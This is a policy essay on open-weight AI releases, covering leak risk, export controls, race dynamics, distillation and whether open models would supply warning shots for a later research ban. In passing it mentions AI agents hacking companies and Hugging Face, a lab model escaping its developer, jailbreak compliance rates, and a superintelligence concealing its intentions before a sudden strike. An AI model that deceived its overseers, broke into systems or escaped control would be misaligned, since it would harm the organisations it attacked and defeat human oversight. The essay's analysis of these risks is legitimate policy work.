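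If approved researchers can download a model, a single leak makes it public. If each recipient independently has a 1 per cent chance of leaking the weights in a year, the chance of at least one leak that year is 18 per cent with 20 recipients and 87 per cent with 200. A sandbox is safer for a large group, although it rules out some kinds of research.

A regulator should also test the model in the forms attackers could use, with its safeguards removed and after further training, and leave a margin for better techniques later. Developers are working on safeguards that resist removal and on ways to erase dangerous knowledge from a model. If these methods become reliable, a lab could safely release more capable models openly, but *Beyond the Binary* describes them as early-stage.

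A limit on training compute would be easier to check than a claim about safety, and would partly allow for abilities that appear after release. But it would have to be lower than the limits in some current proposals. Epoch estimates that DeepSeek V4-Pro took 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations to train, just under the 10²⁵ at which the Sanders–Casar pause would apply.

### What export controls can reach

Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after developers lose control of published weights, but only if they are applied at the right chokepoints. The June directive that led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos shows that the developer's servers are a strong chokepoint.

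A government has no practical way to recall model weights that people have already copied. American export rules also generally exempt software that is freely available to the public. The US could require labs to get a licence before publishing weights, but only labs within its jurisdiction. The leading open-weight models in AISI's tests were Chinese, so an American licence requirement would not have stopped their release.

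Chip controls still have some effect after a model is published, because running a large model at scale requires expensive hardware. They could limit how many copies a hostile group runs at once, but not whether it can run the model. This limit also weakens over time. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer graphics chips matched frontier performance within a year.

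Export controls can also slow the next open model. If foreign labs train on the answers of American closed models, restricting their access to those models would leave them further behind. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese AI would be about twice as far behind without American progress to learn from, which would give defenders about twice as long to prepare. That doubling is an upper limit on what export controls could achieve, because Chinese labs also learn from published research and from people who change jobs.

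## How open models change the race between labs

The open-weight lag gives defenders a few months to prepare, and it gives the leading lab a few months before its customers can get an equally good model for free. A lab with a long lead can charge more and has more time to stop and check what it has built. Open release shortens that lead. Free models could slow the race by taking away the income that pays for larger training runs, but published models and methods also speed it up by helping rivals catch up.

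### A shorter lead leaves less time for safety

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) that openness would lead to closer competition in the last stage of the race. He uses "openness" mainly to mean releasing source code and promptly publishing algorithms and ideas. If all developers have the same algorithms, they differ mainly in computing power and data, so more of them will be near the frontier when superintelligence comes within reach.

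A leader in a close race can't pause without losing its place. Bostrom imagines a lab that has a working system but needs another six months to build and test a way of controlling it. The lab could do this work and still be first if it led by a year, but if it led by two months, a rival would overtake it, perhaps a less careful one. A narrow lead also rules out safety measures that reduce a system's performance. If a safe system ran a hundred times slower than an unsafe one, only a lab far ahead of its rivals could use it without losing the lead.

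More competitors make the race riskier, because only one has to go ahead without safeguards. If each developer independently had a 5 per cent chance of doing so, the chance that at least one did would be 23 per cent with five developers and 64 per cent with 20.

Dario Amodei applies similar reasoning to countries. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes his view that the lead over China limits how far American companies can slow down. But when Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer. A lead helps safety only if the leader is willing to slow down and let it shrink. In 2026 the leading American labs were months ahead of open models, yet their pauses lasted only weeks, partly because they were also racing one another.

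Bostrom sees a benefit in a closer race, because one developer is less likely to monopolise advanced AI. Influence would still go largely to governments and companies that are already rich, since chips matter more once everyone has the same code. But if enough chips are already available and only one idea is missing, a small group that could read everyone else's work might find the idea and win the race.

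Bostrom doubts that many competing AI systems would keep one another in check, as some people hope, because developers who share code may build systems with the same flaw. Overall, he thinks a closer race would probably increase the risk of human extinction.

### What a lab can be open about

A lab can publish some things and keep others secret, and Bostrom judges each kind of openness separately:

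| What the lab shares | Likely effect | Bostrom's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Code and scientific methods | Rivals catch up, and useful technology spreads | Good in the near term, but possibly dangerous close to superintelligence |
| Safety methods and risk analysis | Outsiders can find mistakes and other labs can copy the precautions | Good, if it doesn't reveal too much else |
| Capabilities and forecasts | Governments and the public can prepare, but rivals may speed up | Mixed |
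| Goals, plans and governance | Rivals may trust the lab more and feel less pressure to beat it | Generally good |

This list does not include weights, which come without the full training method, so publishing them should help rivals less than publishing everything would. Bostrom thinks outsiders who study a lab's work may be particularly useful for safety, because a lab can fool itself more easily about a system's safety than about its capabilities.

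Methods published long before superintelligence would probably have spread anyway by the time it arrived, so a lab could start open and close later. But a lab that keeps this option can't credibly promise to share advanced AI. OpenAI, for example, now keeps its strongest models closed, although Elon Musk, one of its founders, said that the best defence against misuse was to give AI to as many people as possible.

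### Free models and prices

Any company with suitable servers can sell access to an open-weight model. These companies undercut one another, which pushes prices towards the cost of computing, according to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*. In July 2026, for example, DeepSeek charged $0.28 per million tokens (the short pieces of text that models process) for its V4 Flash model, while the cheapest outside host charged $0.18 for it, according to Mint's *America's AI labs are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals*.

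The evaluation company Artificial Analysis measures what it costs to run each model on a set of tasks. Mint reports that DeepSeek's most capable model cost $0.04 per task on average and Anthropic's Fable cost $2.75. But an open model isn't always much cheaper. The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs* gives $0.94 for Moonshot's Kimi K3 and $1.04 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is more capable. K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, too many for a single Nvidia DGX B200, a server built for AI.

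Developers have moved quickly to Chinese models on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many models. Chinese open-weight models handled 1.2 per cent of its tokens in late 2024 and nearly 30 per cent at their peaks in 2025, according to the Manhattan Institute. By August 2026, Chinese models of all kinds handled close to 60 per cent, as Rogin and Frankel report in *Washington is mobilizing to deal with the threat of Chinese AI*.

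These figures exaggerate how much business American labs have lost. OpenRouter's users can easily switch to a cheaper model, while many large companies cannot switch as quickly, and token counts don't measure what customers paid. In June the use of American models on OpenRouter rose by two-thirds while the use of Chinese models tripled, so American labs lost share even though their own use grew. China's six leading AI companies together earn only about 10 per cent of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*.

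How quickly customers leave a developer also depends on what they have learned from using its AI. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a formal model in which a company that builds on one developer's AI gets better at adapting it over time, which gives the company a reason to stay. If the company can reuse that experience with a rival's AI, the original developer has a harder time keeping it as a customer.

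### Whether open models deter investment

A closed model loses much of its value once customers can get an equally good model for free. Suppose a training run costs $5 billion and the model earns $1 billion a month until an open model matches it, and nothing after that. The lab makes a $2 billion profit if the open model arrives after seven months, but loses $1 billion if it arrives after four. A lab facing the shorter lag could spend less on training or try to release each new model sooner.

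After Moonshot released K3 in July, Dean Ball, now OpenAI's head of strategic futures, called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist", arguing that they deter investment. He warned that a world dominated by them could end in "full AI communism", in which the state provides AI as public infrastructure. The Decoder points out that OpenAI sells closed models and faces price pressure from companies such as Moonshot.

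Ball also described how the US government could scare regulated companies away from Chinese models, for example by having an agency warn about possible backdoors. News Anyway's *China's Open-Source AI Strategy Splits Silicon Valley Over Kimi K3* (2026) reports that he later said this was a prediction, not a recommendation, and that he supports open models until AI becomes too dangerous. David Sacks called such tactics "completely unacceptable" and accused OpenAI and Anthropic, which he called a duopoly, of wanting the government to eliminate their open competitors.

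In *Open Models, Closed Minds*, Stout (2026) disputes the economic argument. Companies invested in Linux, a free operating system that does much of what Windows does, because they could earn money from products built on top of it. Stout adds that free models are little threat if customers will pay extra for the best ones. If customers won't, the extra quality is not worth the price, and losing the sale is ordinary competition.

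Stout's second point is incomplete. Customers might value a better model at far more than it cost to train, yet the lab might still lose money because it could charge for only four months. The comparison with Linux is more useful, although a frontier training run needs much more money up front. A chip maker or cloud company could pay for open models because they increase demand for its other products. Bostrom lists this among the reasons firms still invest in research they share, along with a brief head start and the wish to recruit researchers who want to publish.

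*The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) supports Ball's premise, arguing that each extra dollar spent on training was buying less advantage over open competitors. But investment has risen so far. The same paper cites an estimate that the cost of training frontier models had been growing about 2.4-fold a year, and Amodei's 2024 forecast that a single run would cost $5–10 billion by 2025–2026. Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, 77 per cent more than the year before, according to Tom's Hardware. OpenAI's annualised revenue was over $20 billion in 2025, according to Sherwood News, and had passed $40 billion by August 2026, according to The Business Times.

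These figures make it hard to argue that open models have slowed frontier development much, but they don't prove Ball wrong. Spending might have grown even faster without open models, and much of it pays for running models rather than training them. If free models did take money away from frontier training, as Ball complains, people who fear the leading labs would have a reason to support open release, because banning open models would help the labs that do the most dangerous work.

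A law that forced every lab to publish would be a much stronger test of how openness affects the race than today's market, where only some labs publish. Bostrom thinks such a law could speed up research, because labs would duplicate less of one another's work, or slow it down, because they would lose monopoly profits.

### How followers catch up

Ideas spread even when labs try to keep them secret. Researchers gossip and change jobs, and once one lab has shown that something is possible, others try harder to do it. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* gives the example of AlphaFold 2, which a small academic team nearly reproduced within seven months of its release. Labs behind the frontier can also save money by waiting. ChinaTalk notes that specialised training data often gets much cheaper a few months after the frontier labs first buy it.

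Distillation, or training one model on another's answers, is faster still. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* reports that when DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its strongest one, the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 per cent.

Anthropic says Chinese companies do this to its models. Toner (2026) told a Senate committee that, by Anthropic's account, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax used more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million exchanges. In September, Anthropic reported that five Chinese firms had collected more than 180 million messages in five months.

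Anthropic says new defences have cut the data that distillers collect from its models by 90 to 99 per cent, at a cost of perhaps 5 to 7 per cent of its revenue, but it expects people to find ways round them. A rival can run an open model itself, without any such defences, and generate as many answers as its chips allow.

It is unclear how much of China's progress comes from copying. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese labs would be about twice as far behind without it. The estimate is based on America's roughly sixteenfold advantage in computing power, which on past trends should give it a longer lead than it has. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* argues that distillation can improve a model only so far and that Chinese labs have also made real innovations. The role of copying in K3 is disputed. The White House science adviser Michael Kratsios says Moonshot built the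 model by distilling Fable. In *On Kimi K3*, Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that copying contributed but thinks it explains far from all of the model's performance. K3's size explains many of its gains, and its preliminary score was exactly on the existing trend for Chinese models.

Followers can also push leaders to move faster. According to Mowshowitz, when DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 with a free app that showed the model's reasoning, other labs had to show their models' reasoning too and release several models earlier than planned. Mint says Anthropic and OpenAI must "sprint" to stay ahead of labs that give their models away. These claims are plausible, but they are weak evidence about the race to superintelligence. A lab can release a finished model earlier without training the next one faster, and the closed labs would be competing with one another anyway.

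Copying may also keep followers from overtaking the leader. Zhang Yiming, ByteDance's founder, banned its AI lab from distilling other companies' models. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* cites a Chinese outlet's paraphrase of his reasoning, which was that distillation could keep closing the gap but would make it difficult to truly surpass the leader. Zhang admitted that ByteDance was falling behind because of the ban. Since 2023, every model at the frontier of Epoch AI's capability index has been American.

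Bostrom argues that a close race leaves no time to pause. His argument is weaker where rivals depend on copying the leader, because a slower leader gives them less to copy. This doesn't help OpenAI to pause if its closest rival is Anthropic. Rivals might also soon stop depending on copying. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) worries that Chinese developers are locking in gains just before AI becomes able to speed up its own development. Anthropic claims that stricter chip controls and an end to distillation could give the US a lead of 12 to 24 months, which would leave more time for a pause, but Anthropic would also gain commercially from weaker Chinese rivals.

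### What a group can do with downloaded weights

Someone who downloads a model can use it and adapt it with little computing power. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token. Training a model with 7 billion weights on 800,000 examples of 5,000 tokens each would therefore take about 1.7 × 10²⁰ operations, which a single H100 chip could do in about five days at 40 per cent of its full speed.

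Building a frontier model from scratch takes several hundred thousand times as much computation. Colville estimates in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble* that training OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took about 10²⁶ operations. A lab would need about 29,000 H100s to do that in 100 days, and they would cost roughly $900 million at the 2025 price. The largest Chinese training runs used about a fifth as much computation, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

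Open weights let a small group use an existing model, but they don't enable it to compete at the frontier. Companies with thousands of chips but no frontier model of their own benefit most in the race, because they can skip most of the initial training and use their computing power to improve the model. The Manhattan Institute says some of the largest American open releases of 2026 started from Chinese models.

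Even these companies would find it expensive to overtake the leaders. American firms now spend more than half their computing power on reinforcement learning and related techniques, in which a model tries different solutions until it finds ones that work, up from a twentieth in early 2024. A downloaded model includes the results of any reinforcement learning its developer did, but a lab that wants to go further has to pay for its own.

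Better algorithms would lower these costs over time, and AI that can do research might change the comparison more abruptly. A group with a strong open model could then set many copies to work on a successor. But the leading labs would still have more chips and better models.

### Chinese models as a check on American labs

Open models limit closed labs' power over their customers, because a customer with its own copy of an open model can keep working when a lab raises its prices or a government cuts off access. In the op-ed *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake*, Xu and Nathan Lambert call open models the only counterweight that start-ups and universities have to OpenAI and Anthropic. Mint reports that many companies reconsidered how much they depended on a single lab and experimented with open models after Fable went offline for about three weeks in June.

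They are a much weaker check on a lab that builds something far stronger and keeps it for internal use.

The open models that provide this counterweight are also mostly Chinese, which creates other problems. In a 2025 test by a US government agency, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests when testers used common jailbreaks, compared with 8 per cent for American models. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. The Manhattan Institute, which cites these results, says there is no public evidence that the Chinese state has planted a backdoor in any model.

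Nor is it certain that Chinese labs will keep publishing their best work. Ball was surprised that Beijing allowed it, and put this down mainly to officials not taking the risks of AI seriously. On 16 October 2026, three months after K3's release, two Chinese ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. A Chinese company would need a licence to export the weights or private source code of a model that met any one of three conditions:

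- its training took at least 10²⁶ operations;
- it has at least 2 trillion weights;
- it ranks in the world's top ten on a measure such as performance or usage.

No released Chinese model had reached the first limit by then, and only four, including K3, had passed the second. The third could cover many more, because the draft doesn't specify which ranking to use, and a model might need to be in the top ten on only one measure. AI with powerful hacking abilities would face an outright export ban. The commerce ministry said it wanted to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026).

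The draft would exempt models that are already public, and the government promised automatic licences for open-source technology. If officials grant these freely, the rules may add little more than paperwork. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, thinks Beijing is making clear that it can stop open releases, though it is not doing so now. Shivam (2026), in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, says the draft would also leave access through apps and developers' servers largely unrestricted. A Chinese lab could therefore avoid the licensing rules by switching to closed release, and still sell abroad.

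American closed labs would gain if that happened, because they could charge for each new model for longer.

The Manhattan Institute wants American labs to publish more models, so that other countries depend less on China. It proposes protecting labs from antitrust law when they cooperate on security and on preventing distillation. In return, the labs would release capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, after independent tests of the risks. The strongest models would stay closed, and start-ups could plan around the next open release without worrying that Beijing might block it.

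## The argument that open models build the case for a later ban

Some people who want advanced AI research banned support open-weight releases today. They think most people judge hypothetical dangers badly but respond well to clear evidence. Models that anyone can run would supply that evidence and help prove the need for a ban while there is still time to enact one.

A more detailed version of the claim is that if a lab publishes each model soon after training it, people who want to do harm quickly try the worst things it can do. Society then gets warning shots, meaning harmful or alarming events short of catastrophe, while models are still fairly weak. If the lab keeps its models secret, nobody tests them this way, and their capacity for harm can grow much faster than public understanding of it. On this view, the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 may have been a few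 bad prompts away from a much larger attack, and outsiders would have discovered the danger earlier if OpenAI had been publishing its models all along.

For the claim to hold, five things have to be true:

1. Open release produces evidence of danger earlier than closed release does, through visible harm or outside study.
2. Society can survive the harm.
3. People blame AI development for it.
4. They respond by banning research, and not only open weights.
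5. The ban comes in time, and still works when powerful weights are already public.

### Whether open models give earlier evidence

It is better to get evidence for a ban from outside researchers studying the weights than from incidents in which people are harmed. But a lab could let approved researchers do much of this work on its own servers, and the more it did so, the less evidence an open release would add.

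Misuse also tests a model, on a scale no lab can reproduce. If thousands of people have tried to cause damage with a model and managed only a little, the model probably could not do vastly more on its own. This gives only a loose upper limit, though, because a misaligned model inside a lab might have access to the lab's own systems and far more chips than any criminal.

The lag between closed and open models weakens the claim that this evidence comes early. Open models usually reach a capability four to seven months after the best closed model. This year's incidents at closed labs were disclosed between five days and about five months after they happened, so evidence from open models would often have arrived no sooner. Some people who make the argument concede that open models may be too far behind to serve as a warning. Open release would help more if a lab never disclosed a capability,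 or if OpenAI and Anthropic openly released their strongest models, which they do not do.

Some of the most prominent warnings of 2026 have come from closed models. Anthropic's account of what Mythos could do set off a media frenzy, according to the Stimson Center, and the Trump administration, which had firmly opposed regulating AI, ordered federal screening of some frontier models soon afterwards. AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #78* recounts the July disclosures that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, also closed, had hacked companies. The argument therefore depends on how much open release adds to the evidence that closed labs already produce, willingly or not.

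Harm from open models can also be harder to trace to AI. A criminal who runs a model on their own computer leaves no record with its developer, so investigators may mistake an AI-assisted attack for an ordinary hack. An attack can't persuade anyone to restrict AI if nobody knows that AI was involved.

### How much harm the argument accepts

Anthropic had warned that Opus 4 might significantly help people with basic technical training make weapons of mass destruction. A rough estimate from 2025 is that publishing the weights of models that could do this, rather than keeping them closed behind good safeguards, would cause about 100,000 additional deaths a year in expectation. This figure is an average over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probability, and is very uncertain.

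In most years, far fewer people would die than that. The figure comes mainly from a small added chance, somewhat more than 0.1 per cent a year, of a pandemic like COVID-19, and is based on a death toll of about 30 million for COVID-19. At exactly 0.1 per cent, the expected deaths would be 30,000 a year. Reaching 100,000 would require an added chance of about 0.33 per cent, or some pandemics deadlier than COVID-19.

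If each death counts as a loss of $1 million to $10 million, the yearly cost is $100 billion to $1 trillion. The researcher behind the estimate doubts that the ordinary economic benefits of publishing the weights are that large, but still thinks publication would probably do more good than harm because the risk of an AI takeover is so large. The researcher puts the chance of a takeover at roughly 30 per cent and expects AI to kill perhaps 20 per cent of humanity on average. Open weights could reduce that toll by helping safety researchers outside the labs and making the public more aware of what AI can do.

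A year of open release that killed a hundred thousand people, about 0.0012 per cent of the world's 8.2 billion, would prevent more deaths than it caused if it lowered the expected death toll of an AI takeover from 20 per cent of humanity to below about 19.9988 per cent. But nobody can measure an effect that small, or even tell whether open release raises or lowers the toll. Open weights also help people outside the labs make AI more capable, which could increase the risk of a takeover. The conclusion therefore depends on a judgement that open release lowers takeover risk overall, which the researcher does not claim to have fully justified.

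The researcher would probably still oppose publishing models that speed up algorithmic progress by a factor of about 1.5, or that can copy themselves and survive without human help. Publishing a model that revealed important training methods to rivals would also be a mistake. Open weights would be much less beneficial if labs gave outside safety researchers better access to closed models.

Some of the deaths are avoidable even with open release. Developers can leave dangerous virology data out of training, which might cut the risk to a half or a third. DNA synthesis companies can screen their customers and orders, which might remove most of the risk from amateurs. Someone who accepts open release for the sake of evidence should want both precautions, because harm far smaller than a pandemic can also provide evidence.

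### Alexander's case for waiting

In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, an August 2026 essay on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander describes himself as neutral about open weights. He thinks they probably won't be sustainable in the long term, but would rather wait for that to become clear than put effort and political capital into banning them now.

His reasoning rests on a theory about governments, which is that people hate preparing for a disaster and punish anyone who asks them to, but react strongly after the first harm. He cites the September 11 attacks, COVID-19 and the Hugging Face incident in support. He concludes that campaigners should press for early action only when waiting for the first small disaster would be too late.

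Alexander thinks that, in the case of hacking, society can wait before banning open weights. Criminals would use open models to do billions of dollars of damage, people would sue a few companies over security breaches, and then the government would ban open weights. Or defenders might hold off the attackers with their own open models, making a ban unnecessary. Since open weights could let people own their AI rather than depend on a few companies, he thinks their supporters deserve the chance to try.

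Bioterrorism worries him more. He is somewhat reassured that the median attack on Wikipedia's list of biological attacks by non-state groups killed no one. He argues that AI will make such attacks twice as effective before it makes them 1,000 times as effective, so the first warning might be an anthrax mailing that kills two people instead of one. He expects the government to panic at that point and ban the models.

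He acknowledges a good objection, which is that attacks are so rare and AI progress so fast that nobody may attempt one in between. How much this matters depends on the speed of progress. Going from twice as effective to 1,000 times takes about nine doublings. If attempts occur independently at an average rate of *λ* a year, the chance of having none in *T* years is e^(−*λT*):

| Time for attacks to become twice as effective | Length of the warning period | Chance of no attempt, at one a year | Chance of no attempt, at one every five years |
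|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 3 years | 5% | 55% |
| 1 month | 9 months | 47% | 86% |

The numbers are illustrative, but they show that waiting is a reasonable risk only if attempts are fairly common or progress is fairly slow. Alexander replies that AI will make attacks more frequent as well as deadlier, and that hacking alone will probably get people's attention.

He makes an explicit exception for a takeover by a superintelligence. Such a system would hide its intentions until it could win with a single sudden strike, as Japan tried at Pearl Harbor, and it would be less likely than Japan to miscalculate. Preparing for it could also take years of alignment research. He therefore calls waiting for the first harm "folly".

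The essay supports only part of the claim that open models lead to a ban. Alexander expects misuse to cause survivable harm early enough to prompt strict laws, but those laws would end the release of open weights. He does not predict that the same harm would stop research inside the labs. A research ban is meant to prevent a different danger, and he says nobody can wait for that one to appear before acting.

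### Saving political capital

Alexander also makes a tactical argument, which does not depend on open models producing evidence. He argues that the companies that support open weights are powerful and sincere, so fighting them now would use up all of safety advocates' goodwill and "still fail". He thinks advocates should state their prediction honestly, leave open weights alone, and save their influence for causes that cannot wait. They may still back a good law that happens to restrict open models, as long as they admit that it does.

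This advice suits someone who wants a research ban soon. A campaigner can demand limits on what the labs train without demanding that people give up models they already have. This approach avoids a quarrel with universities, start-ups and hobbyists, some of whom distrust the leading labs and might support limits on them. It would do less to win over Nvidia, which organised support for July's open-weights letter and would presumably oppose any ban that reduced chip sales.

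This advice may not save much political capital, however, because few people have started a fight over open models. Alexander himself says most AI safety organisations are already quietly neutral. Anthropic, which did not sign the letter, says it has never advocated a ban on open-weight models, as Simon Willison notes on his blog.

### Whether people would ban research

People can draw different lessons from the same harm. *When Guardrails Go Wrong*, an essay from the education company DeepLearning.AI, treats the attack on Hugging Face as an argument for open models, because an open model helped stop an attack that a closed one had started. A reader who accepts this account would want more open models and have no particular reason to want less AI research.

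When the model involved is Chinese, people may blame China. After Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, Dario Amodei asked for mandatory safety testing and tighter controls on the chips and distillation that help Chinese labs, but not for a blanket ban on open weights, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). Such measures could slow Chinese labs considerably while American labs continued, and fear of China is also one of the main arguments against an American pause.

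Even people who blame AI would not necessarily support a ban on research. When criminals misuse a published model, the obvious remedy is to stop publishing such models. A ban on open weights could leave the most powerful labs free to continue, with less competition from free models and less outside study of their work. Someone who fears those labs could consider that worse than either open release or a research ban.

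An AI system that escapes from its own developer is better evidence for restricting development than misuse of an open model. The break-in that Hugging Face disclosed involved closed models, and it raised the question of what labs should be allowed to build, which such misuse might not. On 28 July, 12 days after the disclosure, *Pacing the Frontier* was published with 1,324 signatures from employees of frontier AI companies, though the timing does not prove that the incident caused the letter. The AI Safety Newsletter describes it as a call to control the pace of AI development, which is much milder than a ban.

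Open release also creates opponents of a later ban, because every company, university and hobbyist that comes to rely on open models has something to lose from restrictions. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #179 Part 2*, complains that some supporters of open models object even to a bill that in practice restricts only the closed labs, because they see it as an attack on open source. He argues that no law can both let anyone publish any model and deal with catastrophic risks. If he is right about these supporters, years of open release could make a research ban less likely, even if the evidence for one improved.

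### What published weights do to a later ban

The most serious objection is that a ban might come too late to control the models that made people want it. Hendrix (2026) reports in *Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos Export Ban* that the June directive on Fable 5 and Mythos covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could comply by switching both models off, but nobody could carry out a similar order for a model that thousands of people had downloaded.

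Even that order had a limited effect. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* argues that an export control works only on something that exists in one place. Moonshot published Kimi K2.7-Code the week of the order, and Z.ai published GLM-5.2 days later. Transformer calls these models comparable to the restricted ones, although GLM-5.2 was some months behind on cyber tasks.

A ban on training would stop new models from appearing, but people could still make existing models more useful by building better harnesses. A harness is the software around a model that gives it tools and coordinates its work, sometimes across several models. Schneier (2026), in *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle*, writes that smaller open models with sophisticated harnesses can equal frontier models. He gives the example of the Czech company Aisle, which used a smaller, cheaper model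 and a better harness to reproduce Mythos' results in finding software flaws. Results on one kind of task do not show that a harness can close every gap, but people could keep improving harnesses on private computers for years after a ban, unseen by inspectors.

People could also use downloaded models to develop better training methods, which would make a research ban harder to enforce if it relied on governments watching a small number of experts. So far this is a limited problem. In 2016, Alexander was among the critics of OpenAI's original plan to publish its work, because he assumed that anyone with the published algorithms could become a frontier lab. He is less worried now because people can use an open model but cannot improve on it without enormous computing power. Keeping weights closed isn't a perfect alternative, since someone could steal them before or during a ban.

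But the models that would provide the best evidence for a ban are also the worst ones to have in circulation when it begins. A weak model can be published safely but won't alarm anyone. The plan requires a model that can do enough harm to change people's minds but can't help them build a more dangerous one. Hacking and AI research both require excellent programming, so a model that is good at one may well be good at the other, and open release could serve the plan only briefly.

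### When opening now would pay off

A simple calculation brings these points together. Let *R* be the risk of extinction without a timely ban and *r* the risk with one. Let *p*<sub>open</sub> and *p*<sub>closed</sub> be the chances of a timely ban under open and closed release, and let *d* be the direct risk that open release adds, for instance through misuse or a closer race between labs. Open release lowers the total risk if

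(*p*<sub>open</sub> − *p*<sub>closed</sub>) × (*R* − *r*) > *d*

Suppose *R* is 20 per cent and *r* is 5 per cent. Suppose also that open release raises the chance of a timely ban from 10 to 25 per cent. The left side is then 0.15 × 15 = 2.25 percentage points, so *d* must be below that.

This assumes that the ban works equally well in both cases. If published weights weaken it, *r* is higher under open release, and the condition becomes

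*p*<sub>open</sub> × (*R* − *r*<sub>open</sub>) − *p*<sub>closed</sub> × (*R* − *r*<sub>closed</sub>) > *d*

With *r* at 10 per cent under open release and still 5 per cent under closed release, the left side is 2.5 − 1.5, so *d* must stay below 1 point. At 14 per cent nothing is left, and open release fails to lower the total risk even if it adds no direct risk at all. The table gives the limit on *d* for other chances of a ban:

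| Chance of a timely ban under open release | *r* = 5% under open release | *r* = 10% | *r* = 14% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0.75 points | 0 | Already worse by 0.6 points |
| 25% | 2.25 points | 1 point | 0 |
| 40% | 4.5 points | 2.5 points | 0.9 points |

A rise from 10 to 25 per cent is a lot to expect. Under closed release there is a 90 per cent chance of no timely ban, and open release would have to produce a timely ban in a sixth of those cases. The evidence would have to come earlier, and people would have to blame AI development, ban research, and do so in time. Each of these four steps would need about a 64 per cent chance, given that the earlier ones had happened. If each had a 50 per cent chance, the chance of a timely ban would rise only to about 16 per cent. The limit on *d* would then be 0.84 points with an unweakened ban, and almost zero if *r* were 10 per cent. The calculation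 also leaves out any ban that supporters of open models would block.

Misuse on the scale of the 2025 estimate would hardly affect the result. Ten years at 100,000 deaths a year would kill about 0.012 per cent of humanity, far less than any of the positive limits in the table. A closer race would matter much more. If it raised the risk without a timely ban from 20 to 22 per cent, it would add 1.5 points to the total, because there would still be no timely ban in 75 per cent of cases. That increase is within the limit if the ban remains fully effective, but not if published weights have raised *r* to 10 per cent.

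The plan therefore works best if labs stop publishing before their models can substantially speed up AI research. Open models would still provide some evidence of misuse, and a later ban would be easier to enforce. But somebody would have to decide when to stop and make every lab comply, including the Chinese labs that publish the strongest open models.

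## Whether harm and public evidence have led to restrictions

People who want to publish models now and ban research later expect alarming events to change the law. Many such events occurred in 2026, and open letters, several bills and a voluntary agreement between AI companies and the White House followed. But by early December Congress had not passed a ban or a pause. Most of the incidents that lawmakers cited involved closed models, which weakens the claim that open release helps make the case for a ban.

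### What makes a warning shot effective

Some researchers who want an immediate halt to frontier development have set out eight criteria for a warning shot that leads to effective action. They apply them to several kinds of event, including an AI-assisted pandemic and a cyberattack on critical infrastructure such as a power grid. The table summarises their reasoning:

| Criterion | What it requires | AI-assisted pandemic | Cyberattack on infrastructure |
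|---|---|---|---|
| Likely | The event happens | Plausible | Very plausible |
| Timely | There is still time to respond | Doubtful, because a severe pandemic could overwhelm governments while AI development continued | Probably, since such attacks already happen |
| Visceral | People feel the impact | Strong | Strong if it disrupts daily life |
| Sudden | The harm comes within a short time | Strong | Doubtful, because people may get used to steadily worse attacks |
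| Unexpected | It changes what people believe | Strong | Weak, unless the damage or AI's role is surprisingly large |
| Attributed to AI | People think AI caused it | Weak | Fairly strong |
| Backlash | People turn against further AI development | Weak | Doubtful, because people may want more AI for defence |
| Response ready | Somebody has a workable policy to offer | Not assessed | Not assessed |

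They leave out the last criterion because it depends on what campaigners and officials have prepared, whatever the event.

An AI-assisted pandemic would get people's attention, but they might not blame AI. Scientists still disagree about where COVID-19 came from, and investigators would have to show both that somebody made the pathogen and that AI was important in making it. Even then, the public might want more AI, because it could help to detect outbreaks and develop vaccines.

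Cyberattacks get attention mainly when they disrupt ordinary life. In 2015 hackers cut off power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, and few people outside the security field remember it. The 2021 ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, led to fuel shortages, panic buying and White House involvement, although it never reached the pipeline's controls.

If an event had an 80 per cent chance of meeting each of the eight criteria, given that it had met the previous ones, it would have only a 17 per cent chance of meeting them all. Requiring all eight is probably too strict, since a very damaging attack could provoke a response even if everybody had expected it. The researchers conclude that there may well be no warning shot that produces an adequate response, and that governments should therefore act now.

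### Tracing an attack to AI

Release policy matters most for whether harm can be traced to AI. When an attacker uses a hosted model, the developer may have a record of the requests. In 2025, for example, Anthropic detected a hacking operation in which its model Claude carried out most of the steps, and could tell the public that AI was responsible.

These records can be incomplete, because a developer may delete ordinary conversations, fail to recognise a dangerous one, or prefer not to reveal that its product helped an attacker.

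A downloaded model leaves no such record, but investigators may find evidence in the victim's systems, or on the attacker's computer if they can seize it. When hackers breached nine Mexican government agencies in 2025 and 2026, the speed at which they changed their code suggested that they were using AI. Such evidence can show that AI was involved without identifying the model.

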